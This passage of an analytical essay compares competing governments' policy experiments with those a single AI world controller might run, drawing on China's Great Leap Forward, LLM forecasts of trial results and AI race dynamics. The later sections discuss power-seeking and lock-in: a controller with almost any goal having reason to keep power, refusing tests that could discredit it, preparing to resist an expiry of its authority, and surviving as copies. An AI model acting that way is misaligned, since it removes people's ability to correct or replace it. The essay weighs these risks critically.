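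Congress drew on state experiments from earlier in the 1980s when it wrote its 1988 welfare law. But in August 1996 it replaced the old benefit with fixed grants to the states and set a five-year limit on federal help for most families. The final reports on the Minnesota and Florida trials did not come out until 2000. The number of people on welfare fell by more than half within five years of the 1996 law. Economists still disagree about how much the law contributed, because the economy was booming, tax credits for low-paid workers had grown, and every state had changed its rules at about the same time.

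### The Great Leap Forward

China's worst policy disaster also began with something like a pilot. In April 1958, officials in Suiping county, Henan province, merged their farm cooperatives into one of the first people's communes, where villagers farmed together and ate in canteens. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to overtake the industrial countries within a few years, spread communes across China before anyone could compare two harvests. By the end of the year, they included about 99% of rural households.

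Officials then competed to report record crops. In September 1958 a county in Guangxi claimed about 65 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare, hundreds of times a normal yield. Its officials had dug up ripening plants from many other fields and packed them into one. This was an extreme and fraudulent form of the extra effort that Wang and Yang measured in later pilots.

The Chinese government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the true figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. The state took about 67 million tonnes of that, nearly 40%, up from about a quarter of a larger harvest in 1957. It sold part of this back to the villages, but it also exported more than four million tonnes. Most estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 lie between 15 million and 45 million.

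In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that rural areas that grew more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, whereas the reverse was true in other years. They attribute this to a system that set each region's grain quota in advance, took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when the harvest failed. For example, a region that expects 300 kilograms of grain per person might owe the state 100, while a poorer one that expects 200 owes 20. If both harvests fall by a third, the first region keeps 100 kilograms per person and the second keeps 113.

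Provincial leaders' ambition for promotion made this worse. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces whose leaders were full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members, who could still be promoted to full membership. Under alternate members, excess grain collection was about 3% higher and the famine killed roughly one more person per thousand.

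Some people did report the truth. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the exaggerated claims. Mao dismissed him, and the Party then punished millions of members and officials as "right opportunists". After that, a local leader who admitted to a bad harvest risked being taken for an opponent of Mao. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where perhaps a million of eight million people died, officials had the post office hold back thousands of letters.

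### Careers and the single judge

Career incentives explain the false harvests, the spending that lasted only as long as the trial, and much of the tendency to choose rich places. They also make cities less likely to copy each other's policies. Luo and colleagues found that other cities adopt a policy about 40% less often once the official who started it has left office, and that leaders of similar age and background, who compete for the same posts, learn less from one another. For example, Shanghai auctions car licence plates, while Beijing allocates them by lottery.

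Separate governments have ambitious politicians too, and Governor Brownback had a strong incentive to present his Kansas tax cuts as a success. A central government can reduce this problem without giving up its authority. The American waivers came close to doing so, because researchers compared the results with those of families chosen at random, and the governors did not owe their jobs to the federal officials who approved the trials. Such safeguards are harder to apply when the trial concerns the local officials themselves. China's open-government rules and village elections were partly meant to keep watch on local officials, and Kim and O'Brien attribute the reforms' ups and downs to Beijing wanting them more than those officials did.

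When one central government judges every experiment, it can end a successful one even if the reports it receives are honest. In 1961, to end the famine, Anhui province let households farm their own plots and keep what they grew above a quota. Output recovered, and several senior leaders wanted to continue. Mao thought the policy was a step back towards capitalism and stopped it in 1962, and no province had the power to keep it. Some Anhui villages began again in 1978, two years after his death, and by the end of 1983 nearly every farming household in China worked this way. The economist Justin Lin estimated in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) that the change produced about half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984.

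A central government misreads policy pilots partly because ambitious officials produce flattering results. When fifty governments read the same results, some may discount them and wait, but when a single ministry misreads them, the whole country gets the policy.

The central government also decides whether to hold trials at all. According to Wang and Yang, the number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Luo and colleagues find that before 2013, an official who introduced many new policies (one standard deviation more than the average) had about an 8% better chance of promotion. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials gained about as much by carrying out central orders quickly and thoroughly. Local governments became twice as likely to copy Beijing's documents word for word, and some built wind farms in provinces with little wind. Luo and colleagues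 estimate that the costs of this centralization, including about ¥400 billion in lost output, were more than four times its benefits. The estimate comes from comparing industries that suited a region with industries that did not, which involves many assumptions, and the government may have wanted control more than growth. But if they are right, even a local leader who agrees with them would have to give up the best route to promotion to go back to introducing new policies.

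## Whether one AI controller could replace competing jurisdictions with its own experiments

Ambitious local officials helped mislead China's central government about its policy pilots. An AI controller could run its districts without such officials, and it would have other advantages over both the Chinese government and a world of competing governments.

An AI controller could test whether a lower speed limit saves lives by dividing the world into 10,000 districts of about 800,000 people, each roughly as populous as a small American state. It would lower the limit in a random half of them on the same day and count deaths the same way everywhere. With 5,000 districts in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.06 standard deviations, whereas with 25 American states in each group it could detect only effects larger than 0.8. The controller could therefore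 detect the effects of many laws when those effects would be too small to find in an experiment on fifty states.

The controller would also have no reason to free-ride. In the earlier example, ten identical states ran only two trials between them, but a controller that counted everyone's gain would run all ten trials. It could try policies that no party supports, publish its failures, and extend a success to every district within days.

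How well a single AI controller's experiments could replace competition between jurisdictions depends on what the controller can know, how it judges results, and whether it would run trials that might discredit it. People would also need a way to replace the controller if it failed.

### Gathering what people already know

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could know enough to run an economy. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not sensibly compare ways of producing things, because factories and machines would have no market prices if private owners did not trade them. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when there were surpluses.

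Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. But it would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. He argued that statistics cannot convey this knowledge to the centre, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Governments rely on such knowledge too. For example, a district nurse may know which families never open letters from the council and so would be missed by a vaccination campaign that depends on letters.

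AI may make much of this knowledge easier to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI systems can learn from cameras, sensors and transcripts what only the person on the spot used to know, and can process far more of it than any human head office. They model a company with a headquarters and several local managers, who might run cafés. Managers put more effort into cafés they own, but headquarters can coordinate cafés that it owns. If a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, she should own the café. If it can, central ownership is certain to be better when

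*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number headquarters can handle. *λ* is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and *α* is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.5, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6 if headquarters can handle only 20 cafés. If AI lets it handle all 100, a multiple of about 1.5 is enough.

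Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give real examples, including Mrs. Fields Cookies, a bakery chain that used software at headquarters in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. But Mrs. Fields had competitors, so if the software gave bad instructions, customers could buy cookies elsewhere. A world controller could use similar software without facing competition.

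In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb says he thinks AI could just as well move power outwards. He notes that a franchise's headquarters often has the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market a product, while the local manager follows a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain. He also doubts that a model of a company supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies. Tyler and Gerken found that American states lack expertise, and AI could supply some of it, so Goldfarb's argument fits small governments well.

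Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decision-making to keep some advantages, for example in rare situations with little data. They add that it may also be better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when quick reactions matter most. These are also the times when a society most needs to discover new policies.

People may also hide what they know. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* warns that business owners who fear confiscation will withdraw and consumers will hoard or barter, which makes the planner's data unreliable. A controller with sensors everywhere might detect some of this behavior, but only by watching people much more closely than most governments do now.

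Still, AI would probably reduce the centre's disadvantage, and it might bring a controller close to the well-informed central government in Garth and Holm's example.

### Finding out what nobody knows

Some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and most of the company objected, but its co-founder Akio Morita went ahead. People did not know that they wanted to walk around listening to music until they could do it, so better data on their existing preferences would not have helped.

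People also discover what they think of a policy by living under it. In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter and leave the city centre. Most residents had opposed the charge. Traffic fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. The council could not have learned these preferences from a survey beforehand, because residents had not yet experienced the charge.

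This argument refutes the idea that a planner can calculate the best policy from existing data. It is much weaker against a controller that runs trials, since Stockholm learned from its own experiment without needing a rival city. Computer models of planning do not settle the matter either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) reports a simulation comparing central with more dispersed planning, but acknowledges that the simulated planners did not yet face a common discovery problem.

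The remaining difficulty is who decides which ideas to try. Morita could overrule Sony's doubters, and if Sony had listened to them, competitors could still have launched a similar machine. Suppose each judge has a 5% chance of approving a strange idea that would work. The idea then has a 5% chance of being tried if one judge decides for everybody, but about a 40% chance of being tried somewhere if ten judges decide independently, each for their own territory.

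A controller could correct for this by reserving some districts for ideas chosen by residents or by lottery. China's central government gets most of its new policies from below. But the controller would have to approve trials that it expected to fail, and keep approving such trials after most had failed.

### Trials on simulated people

A controller might also avoid some of the cost of real trials by using AI to predict their results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested this on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, predicted the outcomes with 78% accuracy, but they were less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political argument. Some of these papers may also have been in the models' training data, which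 could have raised their accuracy.

To avoid that problem, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) used studies whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Vivalt gave each model the researchers' preregistered plan and asked it to forecast the effect sizes without web access. The newest model she tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect found in the other papers. Its mean error was 0.098, compared with 0.122 for the same baseline. The model's mean error was larger than its median error because its forecasts for a few papers were far off.

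These forecasts are impressive, and the model's uncertainty estimates were useful too. Its forecasts tended to be further off when it gave a wider range, so a controller could reserve real trials for the questions with the widest ranges.

But nearly all of Vivalt's studies were randomized trials of interventions that researchers could test on part of a population. They provide little evidence of how well AI would predict the effects of a new constitution or a tax system that no country has tried. Vivalt expects randomized trials to remain the best evidence and thinks forecasts are most useful where no trials exist. Competing governments could also use the same forecasts to help them avoid trials likely to fail.

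Simulated people can give realistic answers even when they predict the effects of an intervention poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models imitate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on how messages change climate attitudes and behaviour. The imitated answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions. But the models' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the regressions' error.

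Li and Ji then chose the prompt whose simulated answers best matched those of people who had seen no message, the only check a researcher could make before running a trial. For one model, this raised the error in predicting what people would do from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was also too strong in the models' simulations. It was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulation.

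Li and Ji used small, older models, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones do much better when asked directly for the size of an effect. Li and Ji's warning still applies to any controller that replaced real trials with simulated ones. Simulated trials run on the same model would all share its mistakes, and without real trials the controller would have no reliable way to detect them.

### A wrong measure of success

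Real trials can also share a mistake if one authority judges them all by the same faulty measure. In the earlier example of finding a policy that gets homeless people into housing, a government might judge each trial by counting the people who sleep on the streets. That number also falls when the police drive people into woods and empty buildings, so the government could reject a good policy and adopt a cruel one.

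Suppose that each trial has a 20% chance of producing a good policy, and that any evaluator has a 30% chance of using a measure so wrong that the evaluator never recognizes one. With ten trials, the chance that one evaluator finds and recognizes a good policy is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 62%. With a thousand trials, at least one policy is almost certain to be good, but the chance of recognizing it is only 70%.

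Suppose two evaluators run five trials each. Each evaluator has a 47% chance of finding and recognizing a good policy, so the chance that at least one does is 72%.

| Who judges the trials | Number of trials | Chance of finding and recognizing a good policy |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10 | 62% |
| One evaluator | 1,000 | 70% |
| Two independent evaluators | 5 each | 72% |
| Ten independent evaluators | 1 each | 78% |
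| Two independent evaluators | 1 each | 26% |

The calculation assumes that trials succeed independently, that evaluators make mistakes independently, and that once one evaluator has recognized a good policy, everyone else can see that it is good. The last two assumptions favour having several evaluators, as does giving them the same total number of trials as the single evaluator.

But separate governments often judge success by the same standards. If there is a 50% chance that the two evaluators with five trials each use the same measure, their chance of success falls to 67%, below that of a single evaluator with a thousand trials. Separate governments also tend to wait for one another to experiment. In the table's last row, two governments that run only one trial each do far worse than a controller that runs ten.

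Outsiders may also be unable to tell which evaluator is right. Suppose an evaluator with a wrong measure always declares some bad policy a success, and everyone else chooses at random between rival claims. Two evaluators with five trials each then lead the world to a good policy only 58% of the time, which is worse than one evaluator with ten trials. So it matters a great deal that people can see results for themselves, as East Germans could see that West Germans lived better.

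A controller could reduce the risk of relying on a wrong measure by using several. It could check school test scores against pupils' later earnings, and ask pupils what they thought of their schools. But it would still decide how much weight to give each measure. The Cosmos Institute argues that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's results, "can't evaluate its own weights", and that only a person caught up in the situation can evaluate them. That second claim goes too far, since people often misjudge situations they are caught up in. It is harder to answer the narrower objection that nobody outside the controller could act on a different judgement.

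### Whether it would test itself

Ministers dislike policy trials that may prove them wrong. An AI controller might not mind them, depending on what its makers had trained it to pursue or on the group that ruled through it. But a controller with almost any goal would have some reason to keep its power, because power would help it achieve that goal.

The most important experiment would test whether people are better off under the controller. The controller would have to choose some districts at random and leave them to govern themselves for perhaps twenty years. Even a well-meaning controller would have a good reason to refuse, because a free district might build dangerous weapons or a rival AI. It could instead govern some districts more lightly than others and compare them. That would show how much supervision works best, but not how people would do without a controller, since it would still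 be protecting every district and could take back control at any time.

Failures might also be hard to see. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems that summarize records and draft decisions to the officials who controlled what information reached China's emperors. In a famous story from the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, and he later had those who had said "deer" prosecuted. The emperor still had the final say, but after that he could expect to hear only what Zhao Gao wanted him to hear. A group that ruled the world through an AI could end up in the same position, approving decisions based on reports it could not check.

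Niu tested part of the idea on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. As countries moved more public services online, a public database became less likely to list any AI failure there in a given year. Niu found no clear link with the number of incidents per person. This is weak evidence, and Niu calls the test a plausibility probe. It rests on only 80 observations, and better-run services may have failed less often.

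Niu's example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, is more persuasive. The scheme spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and received a demand for repayment. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people. Running the calculation more often could not reveal the mistake, because every calculation used the same averaging.

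The government stopped using the method in 2019, while a woman was challenging her debt in court. A royal commission, set up after a change of government, later found that ministers had approved the scheme without learning that officials doubted it was lawful. Correcting the error took courts, journalists and an opposition party, none of which answered to the department that had made it.

### How bad governments have ended

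Governments that never admit a mistake do sometimes fall, and their successors may then drop the mistaken policy. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers how regimes have ended and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prevent them from ending. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-term future, previously uncertain, narrows to a much smaller set of likely outcomes.

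| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | Why AGI or a single world government might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from abroad | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and fell after 12 years | There would be no foreign countries |
| Death and succession | Chinese villages began farming their own plots again two years after Mao died | An AI system does not age, and copies could survive in many places |
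| Disobedience by soldiers and officials | East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 | AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A government far stronger than everyone else could control the use of new inventions |

An AI system's values might drift as it learned, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest reloading the original version from time to time and asking it to judge difficult cases. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. MacAskill also imagines Stalin training an AI to copy his personality, then filling the army and the Politburo with copies of it. A later dictator might not need to suppress dissent if the government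 could give new AI systems, and perhaps children, preferences that made them support the government.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it, but they do not claim that this is likely. It would require AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, and nobody has yet solved that problem. They concede that their arguments do not rule out every source of drift.

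The role of death is also uncertain. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so losing the protection of mortality alone might matter less than it seems. But a world AI controller could remove all the protections in the table at once, and its mistakes would then last until it chose to correct them.

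Having separate countries would not necessarily prevent lock-in. MacAskill points out that individual governments could use AI to entrench themselves, and if defence became much easier than attack, other countries might never be able to overthrow them. People would then live under many permanent governments instead of one. Some of those governments might still learn from the others, whereas a single world government would have no others to learn from.

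### Several AIs, expiry dates and outside auditors

Supporters of a controller could design it to avoid some of these dangers, for example by having several AIs check one another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a case independently and then following the majority. This would remove random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the systems share. In the homelessness example, a thousand copies of one model would share the same mistakes, so they would amount to a single evaluator.

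To be independent, the AIs would need different developers, training data and measures of success. Even that might not be enough, since Li and Ji's three models came from three companies and missed the real effects by almost the same amount, though this does not prove that they made the same mistakes. Independent AIs would also disagree. If a higher authority settled their disputes, its measure of success would decide the outcome. If each AI followed its own judgement in its own territory, the world would again have separate jurisdictions, governed by AIs.

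Another proposal is that the controller's authority would expire after, say, twenty years unless people vote to renew it. Someone must be able to enforce the expiry, and the controller would have twenty years to prepare to resist. MacAskill calls the danger "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders secure power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty.

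In Rome, a temporary office also became permanent. The republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for centuries they gave up the office on time. Julius Caesar held it for eleven days in 49 BC, was then appointed for longer terms, including one of ten years, and in early 44 BC became dictator for life. His opponents ended his rule by assassinating him, which would not work against an AI with copies on several continents. After twenty years under an AI controller, people might also have forgotten how to run a tax office or a power grid, and might renew its authority because they had no safe alternative.

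The controller could also submit to outside auditors who gather their own data and publish their findings. This would help with Niu's problem, as long as the controller could not choose what the auditors saw or punish them, as Mao punished Peng Dehuai. A controller that has made a mistake may ignore auditors who can only give advice, but if they can overrule it, it is no longer the sole controller. Auditors with that power would resemble a supreme court more than a separate jurisdiction, because they could stop a bad policy but would have no territory in which to try a better one.

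Finnveden and colleagues suggest a more promising design, in which an institution resists all changes except those made in a few ways that people have endorsed, such as democratic votes. An AI built this way might prevent war and guarantee elections and freedom of movement, while each district chose its own schools, taxes and laws. This resembles the almost invisible machine that Bostrom described. If the AI could not veto the districts' choices, it would act as a federal government, and competing jurisdictions would again do most of the experimenting. With a veto, it could end the districts' freedom to experiment at any time.

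In practice, a district would be a separate jurisdiction if it could keep a policy the controller wanted to end and publish results the controller disliked. Sweden could do both in 2020, but Anhui could not keep household farming in 1962.

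## Whether ending races and wars requires one controller

The main reason for wanting one controller is that separate governments have failed to end wars, arms races and tax competition. Bostrom adds the less familiar argument that competition may gradually eliminate the things people care about, and that perhaps only a power without rivals could prevent that.

### What competition may select against

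Evolution favours whatever leaves the most copies. It has produced creatures who enjoy music, jokes and friendship, but Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that we can't assume this will continue. Play and display may have spread because they showed health and intelligence, and a future economy might find more efficient ways to show these qualities. If minds could run as software, an employer could make a million copies of a worker who never wanted time off. In one of his scenarios, people replace parts of their own minds with programs that do each task better, until nobody in a rich and intelligent civilization feels anything.

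Suppose that 99% of the world's output comes from societies that spend part of their income on holidays, art and care for the old, and grow by 2% a year. The remaining 1% comes from societies that have given all this up and grow by 3%. After 500 years the second group produces 57% of the world's output, and after 1,000 years more than 99%, although hardly anyone wanted this. A government that foresaw this could change its own society, but not the growth of its rivals. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy to change the fitness function, the rule that determines which kinds of beings multiply. A singleton could tax growth achieved by giving up these things, wherever it occurred, or forbid anyone to create minds that cannot enjoy their lives.

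Hanson fears that cultures now face too little selection to stay healthy, whereas Bostrom fears selection that works too well.

Bostrom's argument is weaker if slow-growing societies can defend themselves. In the example, they are still growing after 1,000 years, and they are in trouble only if others can conquer them or take the land and energy they need. Carl Shulman also objected, in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), that people who care about happiness could first expand as fast as everyone else and spend on happiness later, so they would lose little ground. This requires great patience, and it would not help if copied minds took over within a few years. Bostrom's argument supports a common rule about creating and copying minds more clearly than it supports a ruler who also decides on schools and pensions.

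### War and weapons

A war usually ends in a settlement that the two sides could have reached without fighting. James Fearon asked why they don't in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and one of his answers was that governments cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning a province worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each expects to gain 40 by fighting, so both would prefer to split the province. But suppose one country is growing, and next year its chance of winning will be 80%. It will then expect 70 from a war and demand at least that much, leaving its neighbour no more than 30. The neighbour does better by attacking now, when it can expect 40. To avoid this, the growing country would promise its neighbour 45 permanently, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

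Somebody has to hold the stronger country to an agreement to end a race or war, but that is a much smaller job than governing both countries. Federations do it with a common army while their members keep their own laws, and alliances do part of it. Mark Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that territory changed hands in about 80% of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945, but only about 30% from then until 2000. This decline happened without a world government. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that countries may still try to take territory by force.

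Nuclear weapons need closer supervision. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and punish cheating without any country having a veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the plan failed. Governments settled for a weaker system, in which more than 180 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and international inspectors check their nuclear plants. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, largely through agreements between Washington and Moscow. This approach has reduced the danger without ending it, and the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026.

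Inspectors can find a uranium plant because it is large, but they would struggle to find a deadly virus in a rented room. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion with household materials. He argued that civilization could survive this only with extremely effective policing of everyone in every country. If he is right, how much authority the world needs depends on how easy the worst weapons are to make. Inspecting a few hundred sites might be enough today, but if those weapons became easy to make, the world might need something close to a single controller, with enough surveillance to stop any experiment it disliked.

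### The race to build advanced AI

Competition between AI developers could be dangerous even if all of them fear an accident. Suppose two developers value winning at 100, losing at 40 and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If either rushes, the risk is 20%, and a developer that rushes alone is sure to win.

| | Value of losing is 40 | Value of losing is 90 |
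|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 66.5 each | 90.25 each |
| One rushes | 80 for that one, 32 for the other | 80 for that one, 72 for the other |
| Both rush | 56 each | 76 each |

Both sides rush when losing is bad, although both would do better by being careful. If losing is nearly as good as winning, neither has reason to rush as long as it expects the other to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found similarly that the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each hates to see another win. They also found that it grows when teams know more about one another's progress, so the kind of comparisons that help governments learn about schools could make this race more dangerous.

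In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They argued that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan 2026) reported that competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition were still obstacles.

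In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the American account). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and the two expected to meet again in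 mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two countries had announced no limit on how capable a system either may build.

Amodei has since asked for national legislation that would let regulators block unsafe models and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work (Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have proposed banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Another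 critic, thezvi, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set a good example also encourages others to race.

One country may be able to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

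These estimates are uncertain, and they justify a slowdown of months. A country that wanted to stop for ten years would need its rivals to stop too. Even then, the agreement would mainly have to cover two governments, a handful of companies and the large data centres where they train models. Governments have an advantage because only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, but they would lose it if somebody learned to train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. The remedy would then start to resemble the one for homemade viruses.

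### Taxes and carbon

The global minimum tax shows that separate governments can limit a race to cut corporate taxes without a common ruler. Carbon emissions are harder, because cutting them costs money and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers 5% of that damage would, acting alone, pay at most $10 to avoid emitting the tonne, while a world controller would pay up to $200.

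William Nordhaus proposed a smaller remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the club. In his model, no large, stable club formed without tariffs. Small tariffs were enough to get most countries to join when the carbon price was modest, but at high prices many preferred to pay the tariff. Similarly, from 2026 the European Union charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives governments of countries that export steel to Europe a reason to charge for the emissions themselves and keep the revenue.

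The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that such a rule can work. It covers the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, Witt's example of an unforeseen harm. Countries agreed to phase out these chemicals and restrict trade in them with countries that had not joined, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals covered. These chemicals had good, fairly cheap substitutes, which some uses of coal and oil still lack.

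For each problem, the table gives the smallest remedy that might be enough. These are rough judgements, and the last is little more than a guess.

| Problem | Least sufficient remedy | Discovery lost |
|---|---|---|
| War over territory | Alliances or a common army strong enough to make treaties binding | Reforms that fear of defeat would have prompted |
| Nuclear weapons | Inspected limits on weapons and fuel, with penalties from the major powers | Very little outside nuclear technology |
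| Homemade biological weapons | Control of dangerous materials, and perhaps worldwide surveillance | Some medical research, and far more if surveillance spreads to politics |
| The AI race | Limits agreed by the leading countries, with inspection of chips and data centres | Rival designs for advanced AI, and earlier benefits from it |
| Taxes on mobile profits | A minimum rate that other countries can collect | Results of rates below the minimum |
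| Carbon emissions | A minimum carbon price and tariffs on outsiders | Results of having no carbon price |
| Competition that removes what people value | Perhaps a permanent worldwide rule on creating minds | Unknown, and hard to recover if the rule is wrong |

None of the remedies in the other rows requires a single authority over schools, courts, pensions or health care, the areas where governments have the most to learn from one another. But several of the remedies need an enforcer, whose powers may grow.

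### Designs with a limited centre

The simplest design is a common minimum that jurisdictions are free to exceed. The minimum tax works this way, and Amodei wants American states to be free to demand more than a federal AI law does. But nobody can then observe what happens below the minimum. Governments could learn some of this by letting one small country go below it for a few years, although other countries would soon ask for the same exemption.

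MacAskill has suggested that advanced AI could let states make treaties that bind them in the future, which is what Fearon's two countries need. They might jointly train an AI to watch agreed sites and impose an agreed penalty for cheating. Each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden instructions in the system, and nobody yet knows how to check a powerful AI that thoroughly. The countries would also be unable to leave an unbreakable treaty that proved mistaken. Ordinary treaties let members withdraw, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006. The countries could compromise with a treaty that binds them for ten years at a time.

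The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more general design in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People would form whatever communities they liked, including strict ones, but no community could force its way of life on outsiders or stop its members from leaving. A central authority would settle disputes between communities, protect them from attack and enforce the right to leave. Part of Nozick's case, like Hayek's, was that people don't know enough to design the best society, because human beings are too varied and complicated. He therefore preferred a "filter" process, in which people try many communities, abandon some and improve the rest. He added little to familiar ideas for restraining the central authority, such as federation and checks and balances.

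Nozick's filter works badly if people cannot afford to leave, or if a community raises its children to think they cannot leave. It also judges communities by whether people want to live in them, which may not be the same as whether they are just. MacAskill has a more demanding aim in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His "morally exploratory world" would contain many societies with different values and institutions, arranged so that better ones win out over time by persuading people and attracting migrants. He suggests rules against winning in other ways, including some limit on any one country's population, by analogy with antitrust law. This answers part of Bostrom's worry about growth, but somebody has to enforce the rules. MacAskill accepts the paradox that preventing lock-in may require locking in a few institutions.

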